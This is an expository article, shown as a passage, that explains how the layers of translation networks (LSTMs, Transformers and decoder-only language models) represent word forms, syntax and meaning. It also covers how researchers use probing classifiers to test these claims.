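# How the layers of translation networks represent words, syntax and meaning

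## How a translation network is built, and what its layers are said to do

Neural machine translation uses a single artificial neural network that has learned from millions of sentences and their human translations. The statistical systems before it had separate components for choosing words, ordering them and keeping the output fluent. A neural network has a stack of layers instead, none of them designed for one of these jobs. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every piece of the text and passes a revised vector for each to the layer above.

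Nobody gives a translation network a grammar or a dictionary, but researchers who examined such networks' vectors from 2016 onwards found grammatical information in them, in amounts that differed between layers. People now often summarize these findings by saying that low layers handle the forms of words, higher layers handle syntax, and the highest handle meaning. Whether that is true depends on the network, on what counts as syntax or meaning, and on what "handle" means.

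### From text to vectors

Software first cuts the text into tokens, and the network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Whole words work badly as tokens in languages with many endings, because the network has no vectors for forms that were missing from its training data. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Czech word for kneecap. A corpus of 50,000 sentence pairs contained only one of its inflected forms, and it took 50 million pairs to find them all.

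Most translation networks read pieces of words. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent sequence into a new symbol, up to a fixed number of merges. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. The merges follow frequency, not grammar, so "shooting" can be split into "sho" and "oting", where a linguist would split it into "shoot" and "ing". Those token boundaries don't help the network relate the word to "shoot", so if its vectors carry that relation, the network learned it in training. Some networks read single characters instead.

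Each token has a number in the vocabulary, which an embedding layer uses to look up the token's vector, a row in a table. Training sets the values in the table, and tokens with similar uses tend to get similar rows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "king" and "queen" as an example. A token's row is the same wherever the token occurs. The preposition "in" has the same row in "in the capital", "in March" and "in love", so the layers above have to distinguish the three uses.

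### Encoder, attention and decoder

The classic translation network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In an example from Belinkov and colleagues, the encoder reads the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" and produces one vector for each token, h₁ to hₙ. The decoder writes the German translation one token at a time.

Attention connects the two. Before the decoder writes target token i, the network scores every source vector against the decoder's present state, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the source vectors:

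cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of source token j, and cᵢ is the context vector. The decoder uses cᵢ, its own previous state and the token it has just written to compute which token should come next. The cycle then repeats. When the decoder is about to write "Hauptstadt", most of the weight will probably fall on "capital". The weights thus amount to a soft alignment between the words of the two languages, which the network learns by itself.

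### Three designs

Many of the early studies of layers used stacked LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer reads the sentence token by token, updating a running state at each step. The state has to retain information about a distant word through every step in between. In a stack, each layer's output at a given token is the next layer's input at the same token. The encoder can make one pass from the left and one from the right and join the results, so that the vector for "receives" reflects the words on both sides. The networks of Belinkov and colleagues had two to four such layers in each half, with 500 numbers per token in each direction, so "the highest layer" in their results is layer four at most.

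The Transformer, introduced in 2017, drops the running state. Its layers use self-attention: for each token, the layer computes weights over the tokens in the same sentence and uses them to draw information from those tokens directly, however far away they are. Every layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of language models' energy use, describes the standard design, in which an encoder layer has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network, and a decoder layer has a third, which attends to the encoder's output. The decoder's self-attention also has a mask that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the later ones do not exist yet when the network is writing.

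A decoder-only language model has no encoder. A single stack of masked layers processes the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far as one sequence. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that the training also differs: an encoder-decoder learns the probability of a target sentence given a source sentence, while a language model learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it in the same text, which can be of any kind.

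| Design | What a source token can draw on | How the translation draws on the source | What the top layer delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM with attention | Both sides of the sentence, step by step | Attention from the decoder to the encoder's vectors | Encoder: source vectors. Decoder: the next token |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | Every source token, directly, in every layer | Attention to the encoder's output in each decoder layer | Encoder: source vectors. Decoder: the next token |
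| Decoder-only language model | Itself and earlier tokens only | The same self-attention that reads the source | The next token |

In an encoder, the vector for "Obama" can reflect the fact that "receives" comes next, but in a decoder-only model it cannot do so at any layer, because the mask hides later words. The information that Obama does the receiving can therefore appear in a decoder-only model only at "receives" or later.

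An encoder's top layer produces a description of the source sentence that the decoder uses, whereas a language model's top layer must produce the next word. A finding about the highest layer of one therefore does not carry over to the other.

### What does the translating in 2026

Decoder-only designs took over language modelling after OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), and machine translation has largely followed. The best count comes from WMT, a yearly conference where research groups and companies submit systems to a common test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entries used a generative language model. But of the 33 entries with a description in its table, 30 used a language model and three used only an encoder-decoder. Three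 of the 30 combined both designs. Two of the three encoder-decoder entries came from Charles University in Prague, which trained small networks from scratch.

The 2026 round looks similar, judging by the entries that have appeared. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a system that uses only language models for all 23 translation directions. The models write a pool of candidate translations, refining as they go, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

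Outside the competition, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared general language models, specialised translation models and commercial services on four sets of texts. With a scoring method based on two judge models, Microsoft Translator averaged 71 out of 100, Tencent's own specialised model 88.5, and the leading general models between 90 and 94 when allowed to reason before answering. The top scorer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the two judges. On a second metric, which used a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 83 and Microsoft Translator scored 70, 13 points behind the leader rather than 23.

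Encoder-decoder translation models are still being built. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages. One is a decoder-only model that starts from the language model Llama 3, and the other is an encoder-decoder whose encoder also derives from Llama 3. Older results about encoders therefore still describe a design in use, though it now does a minority of translation work and often contains a language model.

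### One sentence at three levels

Linguists describe a sentence at several levels. Morphology concerns how words are built from stems and endings, and the number, case or tense that the endings express. Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. Semantics concerns meaning, both what a word refers to and who does what to whom. To test a network on any of these levels, researchers need labels they can count. Belinkov and colleagues label the running example as follows. The morphological labels are for the German translation because English has few endings.

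| English word | Part of speech | CCG supertag | Semantic tag | German word | Morphological label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | `NP` | person | Obama | nominative singular |
| receives | verb | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` | present event | empfängt | third person singular, present indicative |
| Netanyahu | proper noun | `NP` | person | Netanyahu | nominative singular |
| in | preposition | `PP/NP` | relation | in | preposition |
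| the | determiner | `NP/N` | definite | der | dative singular feminine |
| capital | noun | `N` | relation | Hauptstadt | dative singular feminine |
| of | preposition | `(NP\NP)/NP` | relation | der | genitive plural |
| USA | proper noun | `NP` | place | USA | genitive plural |

The CCG supertags come from combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which each word's label shows what the word combines with. A forward slash marks something the word takes on its right, and a backslash marks something it takes on its left. The label of "in", `PP/NP`, means that it takes a noun phrase on its right ("the capital of USA") to form a prepositional phrase. "Receives" takes a noun phrase on its right (Netanyahu), then a prepositional phrase on its right, then a noun phrase on its left (Obama), to form a declarative sentence. Assigning the right supertag to every word nearly parses the sentence.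 Predicting supertags is a demanding test because the English data have 1,272 of them, compared with 42 parts of speech and 66 semantic tags.

Words with the same part of speech can have different semantic tags. "Obama", "Netanyahu" and "USA" are all proper nouns, but the tags separate the two persons from the place. "This" and "that" also get different tags, because "this" points to something near and "that" to something far.

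Other labels apply to pairs of words. Syntactic labels mark dependency relations. "Obama" is the subject of "receives" and "Netanyahu" its object, "capital" attaches to "receives" as a modifier of place, and "USA" attaches to "capital". Semantic labels mark roles. Obama is the originator of the act, Netanyahu the one it affects, the capital its location, and the USA the thing that the capital belongs to. The two sets of links nearly match here, but they differ more in a sentence such as "Netanyahu was received by Obama", where Netanyahu becomes the grammatical subject while Obama remains the originator.

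The levels are less separate than they look in the table. The German word "der" occurs twice, labelled dative singular in one place and genitive plural in the other, and only the surrounding construction shows which label applies. "Netanyahu" is labelled nominative, but as the object of "empfängt" it should be accusative. Names in German have no ending to show the difference, so a reader has to work out the case from the syntax.

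### The claim

According to the popular version of the claim, the vectors carry information about word forms and parts of speech in the low layers, syntax in the higher layers, and meaning in the highest.

Belinkov and colleagues, whose experiments are among the main supports for the three-level account, give a more cautious description with only two levels. In their account, the lower layers mainly represent "local, low-level linguistic properties", meaning morphology, parts of speech and relations between nearby words. The higher layers mainly represent word meaning and long-distance relations. This hierarchy sorts properties by both level of language and distance between words, so syntax falls into both levels. In the example, "the" and "capital" are adjacent, while "receives" and "capital" are four words apart, yet both links are syntactic. If lower layers capture the near link and higher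 layers the far one, syntax does not have its own set of layers.

Their networks were all recurrent, too. The claim has since spread to Transformers and language models, where it needs evidence of its own.

### Two older ideas behind it

Part of the claim's appeal comes from image recognition. The review article *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes a deep network as a series of modules, each of which turns its input into a slightly more abstract representation. In a network for images, the first layer typically detects edges at particular angles and places. The second detects arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects. The network learns these features from data, without engineers designing them. Language seems to have a similar structure, since characters make up words, words make up phrases,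 and phrases make up sentences that mean something.

The parallel with image networks is loose. In the image networks of the review, a unit receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, so only higher layers can detect large shapes. Translation networks have no such restriction. The first layer of a Transformer encoder can already use "capital" when it computes the representation of "receives", and the first layer of an LSTM carries a running state across the whole sentence. If their low layers still specialise in local features, the reason must be what training rewards, not how the units are connected. As in image networks, a computation that needs an intermediate result has to come after it. A network could hardly work out who receives whom without some information that "receives" is a verb. This fixes the order of some steps, but leaves largely open which layer they occupy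 and whether all of morphology precedes all of syntax.

The other ancestor is a diagram from the era of hand-written rules. The Vauquois triangle, named after the French machine translation pioneer Bernard Vauquois (1929–1985), has the source language at one lower corner and the target language at the other. Direct translation runs along the base and replaces words with words. Transfer goes part of the way up: the system analyses the grammar of the source sentence, converts the result with rules for that pair of languages, and generates the target sentence. At the top is an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no language, and a system that reaches it needs no conversion rules. This was attractive in practice because translating among ten languages by transfer takes 90 sets of conversion rules, one for each ordered pair, while an interlingua needs only ten programs for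 analysis and ten for generation.

Vauquois's triangle mapped the ways engineers might build a translation system. Its left side rises from words to syntax to meaning, the order in which a network's layers are said to represent them. This makes it easy to compare that side to an encoder and the other to a decoder, but the triangle is not evidence about what a network does after training on sentence pairs.

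A current version of this picture applies to language models, which have to fit both sides of the triangle into one stack of layers. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model uses roughly the first half of its layers to build increasingly abstract concepts from the source sentence, and the second half to choose output tokens from those concepts. On this view, meaning is strongest in the middle layers, and the top layers return to words. The popular claim could then hold for an encoder, or for the lower half of a language model, but not for a whole language model.

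### Readable, used, and in what order

"The low layers handle word forms" can mean that researchers can read information about word forms from those layers. They usually test this by freezing a trained network, taking the vectors from one layer, and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a linguistic label from them. If a probe correctly predicts the label "subject" from the layer-two vectors of "Obama" and "receives", those vectors contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

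Information that can be read from a network's vectors is not necessarily used by the network. Later steps may not depend on it, or the translation may depend on the same fact by another route, such as through a different token. To establish use, a researcher has to remove the information from the vectors, or replace it with information from another sentence, and see whether the translation changes. If a researcher removed the fact that "Obama" is the subject from one layer's vectors and the network still produced correct German, the translation would not depend on that information at that layer, at least for this sentence.

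Layers pass most of what they receive upwards, so word forms may remain perfectly readable at the top, and syntax that is easiest to read at layer three need not begin or end there. An order of word forms, then syntax, then meaning can also hold on average over thousands of words but fail in a particular sentence. An encoder that followed this order strictly would have to settle the case of each "der" in the German sentence before it had identified the construction on which that case depends.

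## How a layer changes the representation of a word

After the embedding layer looks up a word's vector, each layer above revises it, partly with information from other words. LSTM and Transformer layers get this information in different ways, which affects what a second or third layer can add.

### Inside an LSTM layer

At token t, an LSTM layer receives the vector xₜ from the layer below and its own output from the previous token, hₜ₋₁. It also keeps a memory cell, c, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. Slightly simplified, the update in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) is:

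i = σ(W₁(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)), f = σ(W₂(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)), o = σ(W₃(xₜ, hₜ₋₁))

g = tanh(W₄(xₜ, hₜ₋₁))

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the matrices W₁ to W₄. The function σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps each number to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list g is the new content from this token. The gate i sets what proportion of g enters the cell, the gate f sets what proportion of the old cell stays, and the gate o sets what proportion of the cell appears in the output.

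The gate f determines how long the layer retains a word. In the running example, "capital" comes four tokens after "receives". If f is 0.9 at each of those steps, about 66% of a number stored at "receives" is left at "capital", compared with about 6% if f is 0.5.

In a plain stack, the next layer receives only hₜ. Google's 2016 translation system added a shortcut called a residual connection, which gives the next layer hₜ + xₜ, the layer's output plus its input. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that plain stacks worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. With residual connections, the system used eight layers in each half. Because the shortcut adds the input back, a layer only has to learn to compute a change to the vector.

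### Inside a Transformer layer

In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a Transformer encoder layer begins self-attention by multiplying each token's vector xᵢ by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = A xᵢ, kᵢ = B xᵢ, vᵢ = C xᵢ

The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first token takes from the second, and the second token's value is what it takes. To score a pair, the layer multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of d, the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that very large scores make training harder.

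sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer takes the weighted average of the values:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

This is the same kind of average that connects a decoder to an encoder. The original Transformer has eight attention heads in each layer, each with its own A, B and C and with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight results and multiplies them by one more matrix to get a vector of 512 numbers, the same size as xᵢ. It then adds this vector to xᵢ and rescales the sum:

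yᵢ = Norm(xᵢ + aᵢ)

The feed-forward network processes every token separately, with the same matrices for all of them:

zᵢ = Norm(yᵢ + F₂ max(0, F₁ yᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

F₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function sets the negative ones to zero, and F₂ reduces the result back to 512 numbers. These zeros allow the layer to make a particular change to a vector only when a condition holds. The next layer receives zᵢ.

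These equations do not depend on word order, so the network adds a position code to each token's embedding before the first layer. Without this code, "Obama" would get the same vector in "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Netanyahu receives Obama".

### A worked example

"Capital" can mean a city, which is "Hauptstadt" in German, or money, which is "Kapital". Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the first for places and the second for money, and the embedding of "capital" is (1, 1), which fits both senses equally well. All the numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, suppose also that there is one head and no rescaling, that A, B and C leave vectors unchanged, and that "capital" draws on only three tokens.

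| Token | Vector | Score with "capital" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 1) | 2 / √2 = 1.41 | 0.31 |
| of | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.07 |
| USA | (3, 0) | 3 / √2 = 2.12 | 0.62 |

The weighted average of the three vectors is (2.17, 0.31). The residual connection adds this to the original vector for "capital", (1, 1), to give (3.17, 1.31), which points mainly towards the place sense. If the neighbour were "investors", with the vector (0, 3), the same calculation would give (1.31, 3.17).

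The feed-forward step can increase the difference between the place and money entries. Suppose it contains a unit that computes max(0, place − money) and subtracts half of the result from the money entry. For (3.17, 1.31), the unit gives 1.86, and the vector becomes (3.17, 0.38). When the word appears next to "investors", the unit gives zero, so the vector does not change. In a real network, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has such a clear meaning.

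### What more layers add

The first layer of a Transformer encoder can already draw on every token. The second layer draws on the same tokens, but its input is better because the first layer has already added context to each token's representation.

In the running example, if "in" draws on "capital" in the first layer, it gets the ambiguous vector (1, 1), because all tokens in a layer update at the same time from the vectors below. In the second layer, it gets (3.17, 0.38) and can come to represent the "in" of place. This inference takes two steps, so it needs two layers. An LSTM can chain steps within one layer because each token's state builds on the previous one, but only in the direction of reading.

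Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained Transformers to translate from English into seven languages and inspected the encoders' attention weights by eye. More heads focused on the word itself in the first layer than in later layers, where more of the attention went to the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence.

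Some tasks provably require extra layers. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) studied strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aaabba", which has three blocks. They proved that a Transformer with k layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 2 blocks, however long the blocks are, but not strings with exactly k + 3. The proof covers masked Transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. In experiments, one-layer networks scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, while two-layer networks scored 100% on four and 51% on five. Ten-layer networks scored only 62% on twelve blocks, although in theory ten layers are enough.

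### Why depth suits nested structure

Phrases sit inside larger phrases, unlike blocks of letters, which follow one another. For example, "the capital of USA" is part of "in the capital of USA", which is part of the clause. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied this nesting in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), using an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. The grammar starts from one of n class labels. A rule replaces the label with a string of s symbols, other rules replace each of those with s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m alternative replacements, which the paper calls synonyms because exchanging them never changes the label. A network receives only the final string and has to predict the label.

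With pairs of symbols, three levels (L), eight labels (n) and eight synonyms (m), the grammar generates 8⁸ strings, or 16.8 million. Networks deeper than the grammar learned such tasks from about n·mᴸ examples, which is 4,096 here. Two-layer networks, tested on two-level grammars, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings, which grows exponentially with string length.

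Deep networks need fewer examples because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the labels. A network can detect this, treat the synonyms as one symbol, and repeat the process one level higher. To check that trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input of convolutional networks, whose units each read a small patch of the layer below, and measured how much each layer's vectors changed. Exchanging synonyms at level l hardly changed the vectors in layer l + 1 and above. When the researchers removed the correlations between symbols and labels from the grammar, deep networks failed too, in some cases even when trained on over 90% of all strings.

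The theory assumes that every tree has the same shape, that all rules are equally likely, and that no string has two analyses. "Capital", with its two senses, would break the last assumption. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, relaxed two of these assumptions by mixing rules of two and three symbols, which produces trees of different shapes and ambiguous strings. The number of examples that convolutional networks and Transformer encoders needed still grew as their theory predicts, as long as the network had at least as many layers as the grammar had levels. However, their grammar cannot apply a rule inside itself, which English allows in phrases like "the friend of the friend of the president". They also have no proof that ordinary training finds the solution they describe. For the simpler grammar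 with fixed trees, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a stand-in for the rules of one level.

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) applied the model to predicting the next token rather than a label. Correlations are weaker between tokens that are further apart in the tree, so a network needs more data to detect them. With eight synonyms per symbol, each further level requires 64 times as many examples. Transformers trained on strings generated by the model improved in steps that roughly matched this prediction.

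These results support an order from short stretches of text to long ones. They do not imply that morphology comes before syntax or syntax before meaning, because the levels in the grammar differ only in the size of the unit.

### One Transformer, three training tasks

The networks in the Random Hierarchy Model stop distinguishing between synonyms, which is harmless for a classifier. A translation network is more likely to need the exact word, since "receives" and "welcomes" may require different German verbs. The task may therefore determine which information the layers keep.

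Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested this by training the same six-layer Transformer for three tasks, with the same data and the same starting values. The first network translated, and they examined its encoder. The second was an ordinary language model. The third was a masked language model, for which they selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a blank or a random token, and trained the network to restore the originals from the words on both sides. For the main results, they used 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, training the language models on only the English side. Repeating the experiments with English-French data, other amounts of data and other starting values gave similar results.

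Voita and colleagues started from a theory called the information bottleneck. It describes a good representation T as one that retains what helps to predict the output Y and drops the rest of the input X. Formally, it maximises

I(T; Y) − λ I(T; X)

where λ sets the cost of retaining input. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If 1,000 words were equally common, a representation that always identified the word would carry about ten bits of information about it. On this theory the choice of output determines what a network forgets. A token's vector in a Transformer has a second role, however, because other tokens draw on it as well.

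To estimate mutual information, the researchers took the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collected their vectors at 5 million places in the text. At each layer they sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the token.

| | Translation encoder | Language model | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the top vector | Source for the decoder | Predicts the next token | Predicts the token in this place |
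| Information about the input token | Falls slowly | Falls sharply | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Change from one layer to the next | Shrinks steadily | No steady trend | No steady trend |
| Position in the sentence | Still noticeable at the top | Fades more | Fades more |

In both language models, information about the output rose as information about the input fell. The masked model's recovery is possible because a single token's vector can regain information about the input from the other tokens, even though processing cannot create it. The translation encoder makes no predictions itself and has no such second phase. This may explain why Blevins and colleagues found in 2018 that grammatical labels became harder to predict in the top layers of a language model but not of a translation encoder.

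Cagnetta and colleagues note that mutual information is ill-defined when a network computes its representations from the input by a fixed function, with no randomness. The cluster method gives a finite number by sorting the vectors into clusters, but that number depends on the clusters. Voita and colleagues also considered mutual information difficult to estimate directly and used two other methods.

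One method was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of the numbers in two sets of vectors that correlate best. Its score is 1 if each set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The difference between consecutive layers of the translation encoder became smaller at every step up. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at all layers, so in the running example "the" and "of" would probably change more than "Netanyahu". To measure a token's influence, the researchers stopped the other tokens from attending to it at one layer and compared the other tokens' vectors with and without that attention. Rare tokens generally had more influence, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder. The extreme influence disappeared when the researchers replaced 10% of the input tokens at random during training, so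 it is probably a sign of overfitting.

Voita and colleagues also compared nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they collected 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings. For "is", these included "are", "was" and "were". They then checked at each layer whether the vectors closest to an occurrence of a word belonged to the same word. The resulting curves closely resembled those for mutual information. The translation encoder did not separate the words perfectly, and the four verb forms increasingly mixed in a two-dimensional plot, but most information about a word's identity remained at the top layer.

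The same test, applied to neighbouring words and CCG supertags, shows how the other networks used context. Across the layers of the language model, the part of the supertag that concerns earlier words became more important, then less important as information about the next word replaced it. In the masked model, neighbouring words were most important at the second layer.

In the translation encoder, abstraction mostly means adding context to a word that remains recognisable. In the top layer, the vector for "capital" would still be identifiable as that word but would also reflect the city sense and the surrounding phrase. Nearest neighbours show which properties most affect how the vectors are arranged, so a probe may still find properties that have little effect on the arrangement.

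### Measurements on current language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how vectors change in much larger language models, though not during translation. Word order and meaning seem to affect the vectors early. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how similarly different models arrange inputs at each depth. At the very bottom, the arrangements are more similar for scrambled sentences than for paraphrases, but this reverses within the early layers.

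*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the middle layers of Qwen3 models compress features of individual tokens into a representation with fewer dimensions, and that inputs that follow the same rule become more alike there even if they share no vocabulary. Gemma 3 has a similar region with less distinct boundaries. This pattern resembles the loss of word identity in the 2019 language model more than the behaviour of the translation encoder.

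The change can also be gradual. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) traces how the small model Phi-2 builds its representation of a name that spans several tokens, such as "Joao Manuel Pinto". It does so through many small additions, with no single layer dominating.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, made on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. These models rescale a vector before each step instead of after it, so a layer's output is exactly its input plus what the layer adds. This lets the researchers compare the size of the addition with the size of the vector. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the relative size of the additions held steady through the first half of the layers, fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few. Part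 of the fall is expected, because the vector grows as additions accumulate.

The additions changed direction at the same point. Through much of the first half they tended to cancel what was already in the vector, and in the second half they reinforced it. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a single layer in the second half, it still affected the prediction of the current token but hardly affected later tokens. They conclude that the first half gathers context and the second half refines the prediction. Most of these results rest on ten maths problems, so other kinds of text might give different results.

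In the same study, Csordás and colleagues found no sign that problems with more steps depend on later layers, either in maths problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that chain several facts. Later layers should matter more for such problems if models used their layers to build one intermediate result on another. The proofs about depth show what extra layers make possible, but trained models may not take advantage of it. When the researchers matched the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, the best matches were at the same relative height, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers. If that holds generally, a result for the third of six layers should be compared with the middle of a deeper model.

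## How researchers read linguistic information from a layer

Researchers usually use probes to find out which linguistic information a vector contains, because the size and direction of a layer's changes don't show this. How informative a probe's score is depends on the type of classifier, the amount of training data, and the baseline.

### The procedure

Belinkov and colleagues followed the same steps for every linguistic property. They first trained a network to translate, using 2 to 2.5 million sentence pairs without linguistic labels. They then froze its weights, ran labelled sentences through it and saved the vector of every word at every layer. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier to predict the labels from the vectors and measured its accuracy on new sentences. For English parts of speech, for example, they trained on 14,498 sentences and tested on 8,172 others.

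The classifier is a logistic regression. For a word with vector h, it gives label k the probability

p(k | h) = exp(aₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Each label k has its own list of weights aₖ and a constant bₖ. The probe multiplies the entries of h by the weights, adds up the products and the constant, and predicts the label with the highest total. The probe is therefore linear, and each entry of the vector counts for or against a label independently of the other entries. Training sets the weights and constants to minimise the sum of −log p(correct label | h) over the training words. The probe receives only the vector of the word being labelled, so any information about the context must come from the translation network.

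Each encoder layer in these networks represents a word as a vector of 1,000 numbers, 500 for each reading direction. A linear probe for the 42 English parts of speech therefore has 42,042 parameters, and one for the 1,272 CCG supertags has about 1.27 million, so even a linear probe can have enough parameters to memorise a considerable amount.

A word split into pieces has several vectors. Belinkov and colleagues tried averaging them and using only the last. In an encoder that reads in both directions, they took the last state from each direction, when that pass had covered the whole word. For "shooting", split into "sho" and "oting", they joined the left-to-right state at "oting" to the right-to-left state at "sho". Using the last state worked better than averaging in all their comparisons. For Czech morphological labels, it scored 78.6% with word pieces, compared with 76.4% for averaging,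 and 88.3% with single characters, compared with 84.9%.

To classify a relation between two words, the researchers gave the probe the two words' vectors joined end to end, with the head first. For example, given the vectors for "receives" (the head) and "Obama", the probe had to predict the label "subject". This task is much easier than parsing a sentence because the input already shows which words are linked and which one is the head.

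The labels also affect what a probe's accuracy means. Human annotators checked the syntactic and semantic labels, but automatic taggers produced most of the morphological ones. A morphological probe's score therefore partly measures agreement with the taggers, including their mistakes.

### Baselines and the share of errors removed

Many labels are easy to guess without context. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so the majority baseline, which gives each word its most frequent label, already gets a high score. Belinkov and colleagues gave unknown words the most frequent label overall. For relations, they used the most frequent label of the word pair, or of the dependent word alone if the pair was new.

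Baselines differ greatly between tasks, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. One solution is to calculate what share of the baseline's errors the probe removes:

share of errors removed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose a part-of-speech probe scores 95% where the baseline scores 90%, and a supertag probe scores 85% where the baseline scores 70%. The gains are 5 and 15 points, but each probe removes half of the baseline's errors, since (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.5 and (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.5. A negative share means that the probe did worse than the baseline. Within a task, all layers are compared with the same baseline, so the formula never changes their ranking. It also cannot correct an accuracy that is misleading for other reasons.

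### Untrained networks also score well

One such reason is that a probe can get a high score from a network that has learned nothing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared two-layer LSTM encoders trained on different tasks, including English-German translation, with encoders whose weights were still random. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which makes them more powerful than logistic regression. They trained the probes on 100%, 10% and 1% (roughly 400) of the labelled sentences. The translation encoder in the table was trained on 5 million sentence pairs and used attention. The table gives each encoder's score for the better of its two layers.

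| Task | Probe training data | Majority baseline | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.9 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 81.2 |

With all the data, the probe on the untrained encoder removed 49% of the baseline's supertag errors, compared with 73% for the translation encoder, so about two thirds of the apparent syntactic information required no training on translation. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder fell below the baseline, while the translation encoder stayed well above it.

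Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising which label goes with which combination of neighbouring words. With enough examples, a probe can do this even on an untrained encoder, because the encoder's random weights mix the vectors of neighbouring words in a consistent way. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. The probes did better on untrained encoders than on any of the trained ones, so the trained encoders' advantage in grammar cannot come from keeping better track of neighbouring words.

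Some differences between layers also appear without training. In the untrained LSTM encoder, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 93.7% at the first layer to 90.5% at the second. In both trained and untrained encoders, the first layer was better for identifying adjacent words, while the second tended to be better for more distant ones.

The amount of probe data can change which of two layers scores higher. For supertags in the translation encoder, the second layer scored 92.2% and the first 91.6% with all the data, but with 1% of the data the second scored 77.3% and the first 81.2%. The same reversal occurred in an encoder trained on one million sentence pairs, but not in a bidirectional language model trained on the same 5 million sentences. Perhaps the second layer contains slightly more syntactic information, but in a form that takes more examples to learn. If so, which layer is better depends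 on whether researchers want to measure how much information a layer contains or how easy it is to extract.

### Control tasks and selectivity

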